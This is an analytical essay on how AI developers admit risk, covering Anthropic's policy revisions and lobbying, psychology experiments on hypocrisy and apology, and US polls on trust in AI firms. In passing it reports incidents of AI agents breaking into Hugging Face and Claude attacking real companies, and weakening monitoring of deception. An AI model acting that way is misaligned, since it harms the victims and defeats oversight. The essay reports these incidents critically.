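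Constantin reads the second post as evidence against the first, and the figures do show little sign of a slowdown. But OpenAI presented them as a form of transparency that it thinks should eventually be mandatory, and a company that wanted to look cautious would have left them out or waited a week. The figures make Pachocki's warning more credible, but they also cast doubt on OpenAI's restraint.

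In November both companies released new frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Later that month the company announced its pause on general releases, when it already had a new product on the market.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The listing makes stopping harder. So do Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, because the company has to find a profitable use for the chips it has promised to pay for. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the deals in a public list of complaints about Anthropic in October. Amodei replied that they were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That clears him of hypocrisy over the timing, but the deals still make a long pause harder to afford.

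Anthropic's commitments to growth are much harder to undo than its commitments to restraint. It can cancel its 14-day wait at any time, but it can't easily return the $81 billion or drop its suppliers.

### Promises in the safety policies

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more dangerous, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. Anthropic removed this commitment from later versions and did not mention the removal in the policy's list of changes.

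In late 2025 critics in the online AI safety community cited this in a long argument that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. They also cited two other revisions. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the change only in the notes to a later version. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model to need the third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to systems that process the model's weights.

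A third version of the policy has since gone further, and Calvin complained that it abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. He also said that a separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both documents, saying the company needs flexibility.

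That defence has some merit. A company writing rules in 2023 for the models of 2026 was bound to get some of them wrong, and a rule that no longer makes sense protects nobody. Anthropic also delayed its training run in November, though no rule visibly forced it to. But a promise is useful to outsiders mainly because they can expect the company to keep it even when it would rather not. If Anthropic can revise the promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, outsiders have to rely on its leaders' judgement instead. Removing a commitment without saying so is harder to defend than removing it openly, since the change would have been easy to explain.

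An older complaint concerns Claude 3 Opus, which advanced the frontier of AI capabilities when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Several people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, had come away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company would not do this. Some employees have replied that holding back was once a priority but never an explicit policy. There is no public text to consult, so outsiders can't settle who is right. But even if people misunderstood, Anthropic had a duty to correct them, because it was raising money on its reputation for caution and the misunderstanding helped it.

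The record on severance agreements is clearer. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the ban existed. In July 2024 it said that such terms conflicted with its mission and that it would not enforce them. A critic had already made the terms public, and OpenAI had faced a scandal over similar ones in May.

The governance complaint concerns the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to protect the company's mission from its investors. The critics doubted that those directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive. They concluded that, without stronger controls, employees should expect Anthropic to behave like any other company when a commitment threatened its competitive position.

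The events of 2026 allow a rough test of that prediction. The third version of the scaling policy supports it. The staff transfers and the decision to let METR in count against it, since both went beyond what most rivals were doing. But the critics were talking about acts that would put Anthropic's position in serious danger, and none of these did.

Amodei's reply to Calvin is the fullest answer Anthropic has given to this kind of criticism. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items on Calvin's list better. One was a letter telling Congress that the incidents in which Claude attacked real companies were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which Anthropic later walked back. He also gave his own list in Anthropic's defence, including strict filters on biological questions, the restricted release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based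 in China, and a contribution of 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz, who published the exchange, accepts that these choices were expensive and does not think any of them was a scheme, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. He also thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still fall short of what the situation requires. The critics of 2025 had also conceded that other developers behaved worse, and Calvin's list would probably be longer for some of those developers.

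### Lobbying

Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing of AI models, including tests of whether they could escape control. The following year, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and let the state sue over inadequate ones before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". By the critics' count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests for changes and partly met three. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it.

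In 2025 Amodei argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency. That year Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies", although the bill then covered only developers that spent over $100 million on computing power. By November 2026 Amodei wanted testing to be compulsory, the government to be able to block training, and states to be free to go further.

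Anthropic's position has returned most of the way to where it started. Amodei would say that AI became more dangerous and the rules had to keep up. That explanation fits the last two years well but not the first change, since the company asked for less when lawmakers were considering actual legislation than it had when there was only a hearing. The 2026 request also came after the midterm elections, when Lotz observed that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expected strict rules anyway would benefit from helping to write them.

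Amodei can point to times when he or Anthropic did better. He publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. He says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting regulation was politically risky. Anthropic still supports controls on chip exports, while Mowshowitz says OpenAI no longer does.

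The federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 is the hardest episode to reconcile with its warnings. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June proposals written as legislation. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators will read a draft as what the company is asking for and treat it as the starting point for compromise. Cimino's explanation also covers only the draft's omissions, not why it would have overridden existing state laws.

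### Dissent among the staff

On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's listing, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a different complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he does not know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to the motives of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Soares describes the interview fairly, Amodei was less alarming on television than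 in his essays, although alarming a mass audience might have done more to change those circumstances.

Some of the companies' employees had reached harsher conclusions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

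The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer from the article what share of the staff agrees. It is still significant evidence, because these people know about models the public has never seen, and they risked their jobs to contradict employers whose shares or options many of them presumably own. VandeHei and Allen add that Amodei's essay, published six days later, confirmed some of the reporting.

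OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the pretraining delay and said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a point that applies to much of that autumn's restraint. According to Mills, the companies had been debating whether to stop releasing their best models and keep them for internal use. A developer that did so would lose some sales, but it could still use those models to build better ones, while its competitors could not. Of Anthropic's November steps, only the 14-day wait directly limits such use.

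## Experiments on how people judge those who admit fault

When a developer says its industry is moving too fast and then releases another model, people could see it as unusually honest or as hypocritical. Psychologists have studied judgements like this for decades, but in cases involving music pirates, drug company executives and corrupt politicians. No published experiment appears to have varied what an AI company admits and measured the response, so conclusions about developers have to come from these other cases. The experiments show how people react to an admission, which may differ from how a careful listener should react.

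### Hypocrites who own up

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that people dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived by them. On this account, someone who condemns a bad act implies that they don't commit it themselves. This is more specific than the obvious explanation, that hypocrites' words and deeds don't match.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports on five studies. In the first, 619 people read about possible wrongs, such as an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating in an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the act, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he or she did not commit it.

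Outsiders can rarely see how a developer trains its models, so condemning recklessness should also be an effective way for AI companies to seem careful. When Amodei writes that building AI "too fast is reckless", readers may assume that Anthropic isn't doing so. They may even find his statement more convincing than a direct claim that Anthropic is careful.

The third study compared hypocrites with liars. The characters committed minor offences, such as downloading music illegally or dodging jury duty. On average, participants gave 32 points to hypocrites, who had condemned the offence, 36 to liars, who had falsely denied committing it, and 45 to those who had said nothing. In a repeat with 338 people, the gap between hypocrites and liars shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, but both groups still scored more than ten points below the silent offenders. The safer conclusion is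 that people dislike hypocrites about as much as liars.

The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to a different but equally serious offence, which earned them no forgiveness. A confession helped only if it corrected the false impression that the condemnation had created.

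By this standard, Amodei's remark that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" would do little to improve how people judge the company, because it isn't an admission that Anthropic has been moving too fast. Pachocki comes closer to meeting the standard when he declines to recommend the race OpenAI is running.

However, people rated the honest hypocrites no better than the silent offenders. If the result applies to AI developers, one that warns about racing and admits to racing will be no more popular than one that races and says nothing. It may not apply, since someone who downloads music illegally is no threat to the person judging them. People might be much less forgiving of a company that says it may be endangering their lives.

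Candour can also backfire if it comes before the offence. Big Think describes research on a politician who lied after taking a strong stance against lying. People thought him more hypocritical than a politician who had said lying was sometimes acceptable, but they also thought him more moral and were more willing to vote for him. They seem to have taken his stance as a sign that he would be honest in future.

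This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to make realistic promises. If voters judge companies as they judged these politicians, Anthropic might have been judged more favorably for leaving the firm commitments in its 2023 scaling policy in place and then breaking them than for replacing them with flexible ones.

Jordan and Sommers (2022) reviewed the research in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* and concluded that people sometimes, but not always, judge hypocrites to be more immoral than ordinary wrongdoers. In two experiments on environmental hypocrisy with 962 people, this penalty for hypocrisy was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the hypocrite belonged to the participant's own political side. People who already want AI regulation might therefore forgive Amodei for things that anger David Sacks's supporters.

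### Feeling better than one deserves

People may see hypocrisy even when no one has given a false impression of virtue. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) reports seven experiments with 3,468 participants. Most of the experiments were about people who worked for harmful businesses and secretly did good. In one, 317 people of 63 nationalities read about employees in 20 such situations. When an employee's secret good deed addressed the harm his company did, such as a factory-farm worker giving money to protect animals, participants rated his hypocrisy at 3.76 out of 7. When the deed was unrelated to that harm, they rated it at 3.23. Because the deeds were secret, the employees could not have been trying to impress anyone.

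O'Connor and colleagues think that people object when someone clears their conscience by doing too little. They tested this on 1,008 people with a story about the chief executive of a company that sold addictive painkillers, who gave money anonymously to an art museum. Participants rated his hypocrisy at 5.33 when they read that he had donated out of guilt and felt much better afterwards, 4.48 when they read that he still felt guilty and could not sleep, and 4.76 when the story did not mention guilt.

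Safety research at an AI company resembles a tobacco executive's donation to an anti-smoking campaign, since it addresses a harm that the company's own business may cause. But the research might make the company's models safer, whereas the donation does not make cigarettes safer. Even so, the experiment suggests that people will react badly if a developer seems to think its safety work makes up for the harm it may cause. Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record supports its strategy could come across that way. The apology in *Claude's Constitution* is less likely to, because it leaves open whether Anthropic is doing unnecessary harm.

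Another experiment in the series bears on the argument that competition leaves a developer no choice. Some participants read about an employee who wanted to leave a harmful company but could not, because the economy was bad and he had no other job. They still saw more hypocrisy when his charity work addressed the harm his company did. The effect was almost as large as for an employee who was free to leave (0.47 and 0.49 standard deviations). People may therefore call a developer hypocritical even if they accept that it cannot safely stop alone. They could be harsher still, since the founders of AI companies chose to enter the race.

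Looking hypocritical doesn't always lower people's overall opinion of someone, though. In the first experiment, 310 people read about the founder of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Learning that he was faithful to his wife raised his hypocrisy rating from 4.62 to 5.23, but it also raised their overall opinion of him from 2.52 to 3.10. Likewise, people could prefer a developer that spends heavily on safety to one that spends nothing, even if the first seems more hypocritical.

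### Saying sorry and doing it again

AI companies don't make a risky decision once and then look back on it. They make a new one with each training run and each release. Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, examined a simple case of this in two online experiments, with 242 and 250 participants. They read about a company chairman who approved a project that would raise profits and cause harm, which in the first experiment was harm to the environment. In some versions he expressed guilt about the decision, in others he expressed shame, and in others he said nothing about his feelings. Some participants also read that he made a similar decision two weeks later, and those participants rated his hypocrisy from 1 to 7 as follows:

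| What the chairman had expressed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 6.65 | 6.45 |
| Shame | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Nothing | 3.56 | 3.89 |

When the story ended after the first decision, his words made no significant difference to how hypocritical he seemed.

Choi emphasises the difference between guilt and shame. Guilt concerns a particular act, which a person can avoid repeating, while shame concerns a flaw in the whole person. Expressing guilt might therefore sound more like a promise to change, and breaking that promise would look worse.

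The evidence for this is thin. The gap is only about 0.45 points in each experiment, and the published statistics are inconsistent with it. In the first experiment, for example, the gap is 0.44, but the confidence interval runs from 1.13 to 2.47. A recalculation from the published averages and their spread, with about 40 people per group, suggests that the gap in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. In that experiment, participants who had read only about the first decision were also more likely to expect reform from the ashamed chairman (80.5 per cent) than from the guilty one (61.9 per cent), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

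The gap between saying something and saying nothing is much larger, at two to three points, and appeared in both experiments. Participants also stopped believing in the chairman's remorse once he repeated the decision. When he had expressed guilt, participants in the first experiment rated how guilty he felt at 5.03 after one decision but only 1.75 after he repeated it. They gave the silent chairman who also repeated the decision a similar rating, 1.93.

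This seems to contradict the painkiller experiment, where continuing guilt made the chief executive look slightly less hypocritical. One likely reason for the difference is that the chief executive had not told anyone about his guilt, so he had not led anyone to expect that he would change. The chairman, however, told his committee that he felt bad about the decision and then made another like it.

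Frontier developers resemble the chairman more closely, since they warn in public and then release new models. But neither Amodei nor Pachocki said his company would stop, and both explained why it would continue. People who never expected a change have less reason to feel let down. A developer could therefore reduce the damage by stating, with each admission, what it will keep doing. The admission would sound worse at first, but the next release would be less of a surprise.

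Earlier research that Choi describes found that people see more hypocrisy when virtuous statements come before a bad act than after it, because later statements can look like a change of heart. A company that releases models every few months can't benefit from this for long, because each warning that follows one release also precedes the next.

Choi's experiments covered only one repetition, so they don't show whether a fifth admission does more harm than a second. They also measured perceived hypocrisy, not trust. Participants may have found the silent chairman less hypocritical because he seemed openly callous, which would give them little reason to trust him.

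People can also do something wrong having already planned to apologise for it. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* (Khalil and Feltovich, 2018) studied this with a variant of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other decides how to respond. Proposers could sometimes send an apology with their offer, and responders could reward or punish them. In one version of the experiment, proposers knew that they would be able to apologise, and in another they did not.

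Khalil and Feltovich write in their summary that responders punished proposers once they suspected an apology was insincere. Their detailed conclusion is more modest. Proposers did not make significantly greedier offers when they knew they could apologise, but for the same amount of money, responders gave larger rewards to those who had known they could apologise but had not. If people think the same way about companies, a developer that routinely expresses regret with each new model may get less credit than one that makes the same decision without expressing regret.

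### Getting the bad news out first

Trial lawyers often tell the jury about a weakness in their own case before the other side can. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder". In 1993 they tested it on 257 students, who read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence revealed it before the prosecutor did. The evidence did less harm when the defence revealed it first, apparently because this made the defence more credible. They found the same effect in a second experiment with 148 students, based on a negligence case.

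*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams) found that a lawyer who revealed damaging evidence first influenced mock jurors even without framing it favourably. *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared vague, moderately specific and very specific confessions in four studies. Very specific confessions protected both people's overall opinion of the confessor and their view of his honesty. The researchers found no evidence that vague or moderately specific ones protected overall opinion.

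OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face break-in and Pachocki's explanation of why monitoring is getting worse were very specific. General remarks about mistakes or about the industry moving too fast are much easier to make, but this evidence suggests they would gain a company very little.

Explaining the confession itself also helps. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, asked 201 Canadian students to judge a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 when he also said why he was coming forward, and to 5.73 when he instead described how his team had found the problem. Doing both brought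 no further benefit.

When Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled that experiment, one of their more successful, with five others, for a total of 1,573 participants, the correlation between confessing first and being judged trustworthy was only 0.13. Who broke the news therefore explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in how trustworthy people found the culprit. The paper also gives 0.13 for the extra benefit of explaining the confession, but its other statistics imply that the correlation was roughly half that. The explanations made no clear difference to how competent the culprit seemed.

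This is tricky to apply to AI because the researchers compared people who confessed with people whom somebody else exposed. OpenAI was in a similar position in July, when the break-in was already under investigation, so coming forward probably helped it. A developer whose mistake would otherwise stay secret faces a different choice, because although it may lose less trust by confessing than by being caught, it would lose none if nobody ever found out.

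Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research showing that people find someone who confesses more credible when the offence was unlikely to be discovered. That should favour Google, which reported a training error that only it knew about, and Anthropic, which found break-ins that the victims had missed.

Companies also differ from defendants in having reputations and publicity departments. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder helped an organisation when participants were not explicitly aware that its message was meant to persuade them. Critics of AI companies often tell the public that the companies' warnings are a sales pitch, so few people will read the next admission without suspecting that it is meant to persuade them. In another experiment, confessing helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. If that is typical, Anthropic, which has the strongest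 reputation for safety, may gain less from an admission than a company like Meta would.

### Apology or denial

A company that admits something went wrong can still choose what kind of failure to admit. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a video of a job interview in which an accountant was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the rules well enough, and in others of breaking them deliberately. She either apologised or denied responsibility.

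Kim and colleagues found that an apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial restored more when it was about integrity. The usual explanation is that good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, whereas honest accountants hardly ever commit fraud, so one fraud is strong evidence of dishonesty, and apologising for it removes any doubt that it happened. But Kim and colleagues also found that having apologised was better if evidence of guilt emerged later, while having denied was better if evidence of innocence emerged.

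Apologies work best for lapses of competence, which gives AI companies a reason to present their failures that way. Anthropic did so when it blamed a misconfiguration for its three break-ins, and OpenAI did so when it admitted that it had reacted too slowly, though both accounts may be accurate.

A company that admitted to recklessness would be admitting a failure of integrity, because it would have understood the danger and gone ahead anyway. Kim's results suggest that a company protecting its reputation should avoid such an admission. This may help explain why developers publish long reports about faulty test environments but rarely say they are taking an unjustifiable risk.

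In one experiment on companies in a crisis, however, confessing first preserved customers' trust after a moral failing, though it did not help a company that had sold a harmful product. The two results are compatible, because the company's customers learned about the failing whether or not it confessed, while the people judging the accountant could still believe she was innocent. Denial is therefore most tempting when the evidence is private. Most evidence about AI training is private, but embedded evaluators and employees who talk to reporters make it more likely to come out.

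### When disclosure makes advice worse

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on what happens when an adviser admits to a conflict of interest. Students estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. In some groups, the advisers with a reason to exaggerate had to disclose that incentive.

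Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest gave more exaggerated advice than those who hid it. The people using the advice to make estimates allowed somewhat for the conflict, but not enough, so their estimates were less accurate than if they had not known about it.

An invented example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can lead to a worse guess even when it makes people more suspicious. Suppose a jar contains $20. An adviser with a hidden interest says $24, and the estimator trusts him and guesses $23. An adviser who has disclosed the same interest says $29, and the estimator takes off $4 and guesses $25. The second estimator discounts the advice more but is off by $5, compared with $3 for the first.

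The researchers suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may feel that a warning entitles them to push harder, since the listener now knows what to expect. They may also exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice.

AI executives sometimes disclose interests of this kind. In a January essay, Amodei acknowledged that it was awkward to warn about AI companies while running one. If the result of the coin experiment carries over, readers should be no less careful with the rest of the essay because of that remark, and perhaps more careful. This applies especially to subjects where Anthropic has money at stake, such as the design of a federal law.

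Amodei's position differs from that of the student advisers in two important ways. He publishes under his own name to people who can criticise him for years, while the advisers had little reputation to protect. His readers can also consult his opponents, but each estimator relied on one adviser. However, the estimators could see what they were estimating. Most people have never seen the inside of an AI company, so they would find it even harder to work out how much to discount what he says.

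The experiment suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for removing it or for getting advice from somebody who doesn't have one. It doesn't justify letting advisers hide their interests, since regulators and journalists can use a disclosure even if ordinary listeners use it badly.

### An experiment on AI companies

An experiment that varied what an AI company admits would not be hard to run. Opinion polls can show how much people trust developers, but people who have read Pachocki's essay differ in many other ways from people who haven't, so researchers would need to decide at random who reads what.

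Researchers could start with a fictional developer, because many people already have opinions about OpenAI and Anthropic. A third of participants would read an ordinary product announcement. Another third would read the same announcement with a vague admission added, such as that the company has made mistakes and the industry is moving too fast. The rest would read it with a specific admission, such as that the company's main method for detecting deception now misses a third of planted cases. Half of each group would then learn that the company had released its next model on schedule, and the other half that it had delayed the release by three months.

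This gives six groups. Jordan and colleagues would probably expect a specific admission to protect the company from charges of hypocrisy when it carried on. Choi would expect any admission to make those charges worse if participants took it as a sign that the company would change. The experiment could test whether they took it that way by asking what they expected the company to do before telling them what it did.

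The experiment would need about 2,800 participants across its six groups, which an online panel could easily supply. A correlation of 0.13, like the one in the research on stealing thunder, corresponds to a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between two groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26², or 232 people. The more interesting question is whether an admission has a different effect on a company that delays than on one that carries on. If that difference is also 0.26 standard deviations, each group needs twice as many people, or 464.

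Most existing experiments measure whether people find the culprit hypocritical, trustworthy or likeable. For an AI company, a general question about trust is too crude, because an admission could easily make people more likely to believe the company's next safety report but less willing to let it train a much more powerful model. Participants should therefore be asked about each separately.

Researchers could also show the same people a second admission from the same company a few months later, along with another release, and then a third. Developers have made such statements since at least 2023, and nobody has measured whether the public believes them more or less each time.

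## What surveys show about trust in AI developers

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but they have seldom asked how people react when an AI executive warns them about it. The survey that comes closest is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). The polling firm asked 1,087 US adults open-ended questions between 23 March and 3 April 2026, recorded their spoken answers, and sorted the transcripts into categories.

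### Believing Musk without trusting him

Slingshot told respondents that Elon Musk had called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and said it was much more dangerous than nuclear warheads. It then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" The firm reported that the warning made an impression on many people, but that a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risks. Several remarked, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it. A significant minority thought his intelligence and track record made him a better choice than most.

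Slingshot reported "a majority" in its written summary but gave no percentage. The firm also asked only about trust, not about whether the warning was true, so its claim that the warning impressed many people is an inference from their answers about trust. Someone who just said "no" might have believed Musk's warning or might have thought it was nonsense.

A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to measure the gap properly, and publish the share who both believed the warning and distrusted Musk. Suppose 60 per cent believed the warning and 55 per cent distrusted him. Those figures add up to 115, so at least 15 per cent must have done both, but the true share could be anything up to 55 per cent.

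Musk is also an odd test case. Slingshot found that people's opinions of Grok, his company's chatbot, depended mostly on what they already thought of him. Respondents were also told that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. That question comes before the one about risk in the published list. If the questions were asked in that order, people heard this shortly before saying whether they trusted Musk to manage AI's dangers. Amodei or Altman might not get the same result.

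Another Slingshot question quoted an unnamed "AI executive" as saying that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. In response, 48 per cent of respondents expressed fear or firmly opposed AI replacing workers. Slingshot did not ask whether they trusted the executive.

According to Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, the firm managed the launch of that think tank, which campaigns for rules to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. This is no reason to think that the firm invented anything, but its interest in the subject could have influenced how it sorted spoken answers into categories, which takes more judgement than counting ticked boxes.

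Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence on who finds executives' warnings persuasive. In late July, the research firm told focus groups that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard, and the argument worked much better. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and reported no scores, so this is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that people would find an attack that happened more persuasive than an executive's forecast.

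### How much people trust the companies

Anthropic (2026) commissioned one of the largest surveys on the subject, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. By comparison, 20 per cent trusted the federal government and 43 per cent trusted independent experts. The large sample reduces random error to about half a percentage point, but it can't correct for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't.

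A survey in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether people think AI developers are sincere. The research company Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026 which of several statements about American AI companies they agreed with. Only 13 per cent agreed that the companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". The same share agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks, and 12 per cent agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy.

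The other 87 per cent don't necessarily consider the companies insincere, since only 31 per cent agreed with even the most popular positive statement, that the companies make information easier to access. A fairer comparison is with the 33 per cent who agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". That figure is surprising because the industry's leaders had been talking about extinction for three years, though many respondents may have had jobs or privacy in mind. Only 20 per cent saw a real risk that the companies' products would end human civilisation.

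People are also inconsistent about who should monitor AI safety. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports the answers of 1,000 adults surveyed on 18 August. The most popular choice, with 23 per cent, was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines. But 18 per cent chose a coalition of AI companies' technology leaders, 13 per cent an international board of industry experts, and 11 per cent an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. Together, these three industry bodies got 42 per cent. Respondents may think companies will monitor one another, or they may just have been choosing from the options offered.

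In the same survey, 72 per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55 per cent said this would increase their trust in AI models. This suggests that restraint might earn some trust, though people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and Just Capital did not use a random sample.

This distrust is not new. In July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, the think tank that Slingshot helped to launch. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and 72 per cent wanted to slow its development. Just Capital also found 72 per cent three years later, but with a different question. Most of the admissions described earlier came after 2023, so they cannot have created the distrust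 that YouGov found.

### Polls after the September calls

Several polls taken since Amodei's essay of 12 September asked whether people want a slowdown, but none appears to have asked whether people think the companies are sincere in calling for one. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Slowing down would be a good thing, said 55 per cent, while 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing.

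CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A week later, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

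In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Of the September results, this one sounds worst for the companies, but it is probably the hardest to interpret because people could give this answer whether or not they believed what the companies say about themselves. Some of them surely think the companies are lying about their concern, but anyone who believed Pachocki when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough should have given the same answer.

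The best available evidence on perceived motives comes from a May survey that asked why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. CBS News (2026) found that large majorities of 2,064 adults thought AI companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Somewhat smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks easier. Many respondents must therefore have attributed both selfish and unselfish motives to AI companies.

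Two-thirds of those respondents also doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. When a developer asks Washington to restrain it, most people want the same thing, but many of them don't expect the government to manage it.

### Why the trends prove little

Trust has recently fallen while the companies have been admitting more about the risks they take, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent.

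Gallup asked about businesses in general, not AI developers. The trend also looks less like steady erosion over a longer period. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, then fell to 31 per cent before rising to 39 per cent. Trust in businesses was still somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024, and AI executives were warning about catastrophe throughout this period.

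Other changes over the same period could easily explain the decline. Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent. Among adults under 30 it rose from 62 to 75 per cent, while their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and only 21 per cent supported them. In Laughlin's figures, net trust in leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) rose to about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. He notes that this fall coincided with layoffs that companies attributed to AI, scandals over chatbots and mental health, and the spread of deepfakes.

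Falling trust might also lead to admissions, because an executive who sees voters turning against AI has more reason to call for regulation.

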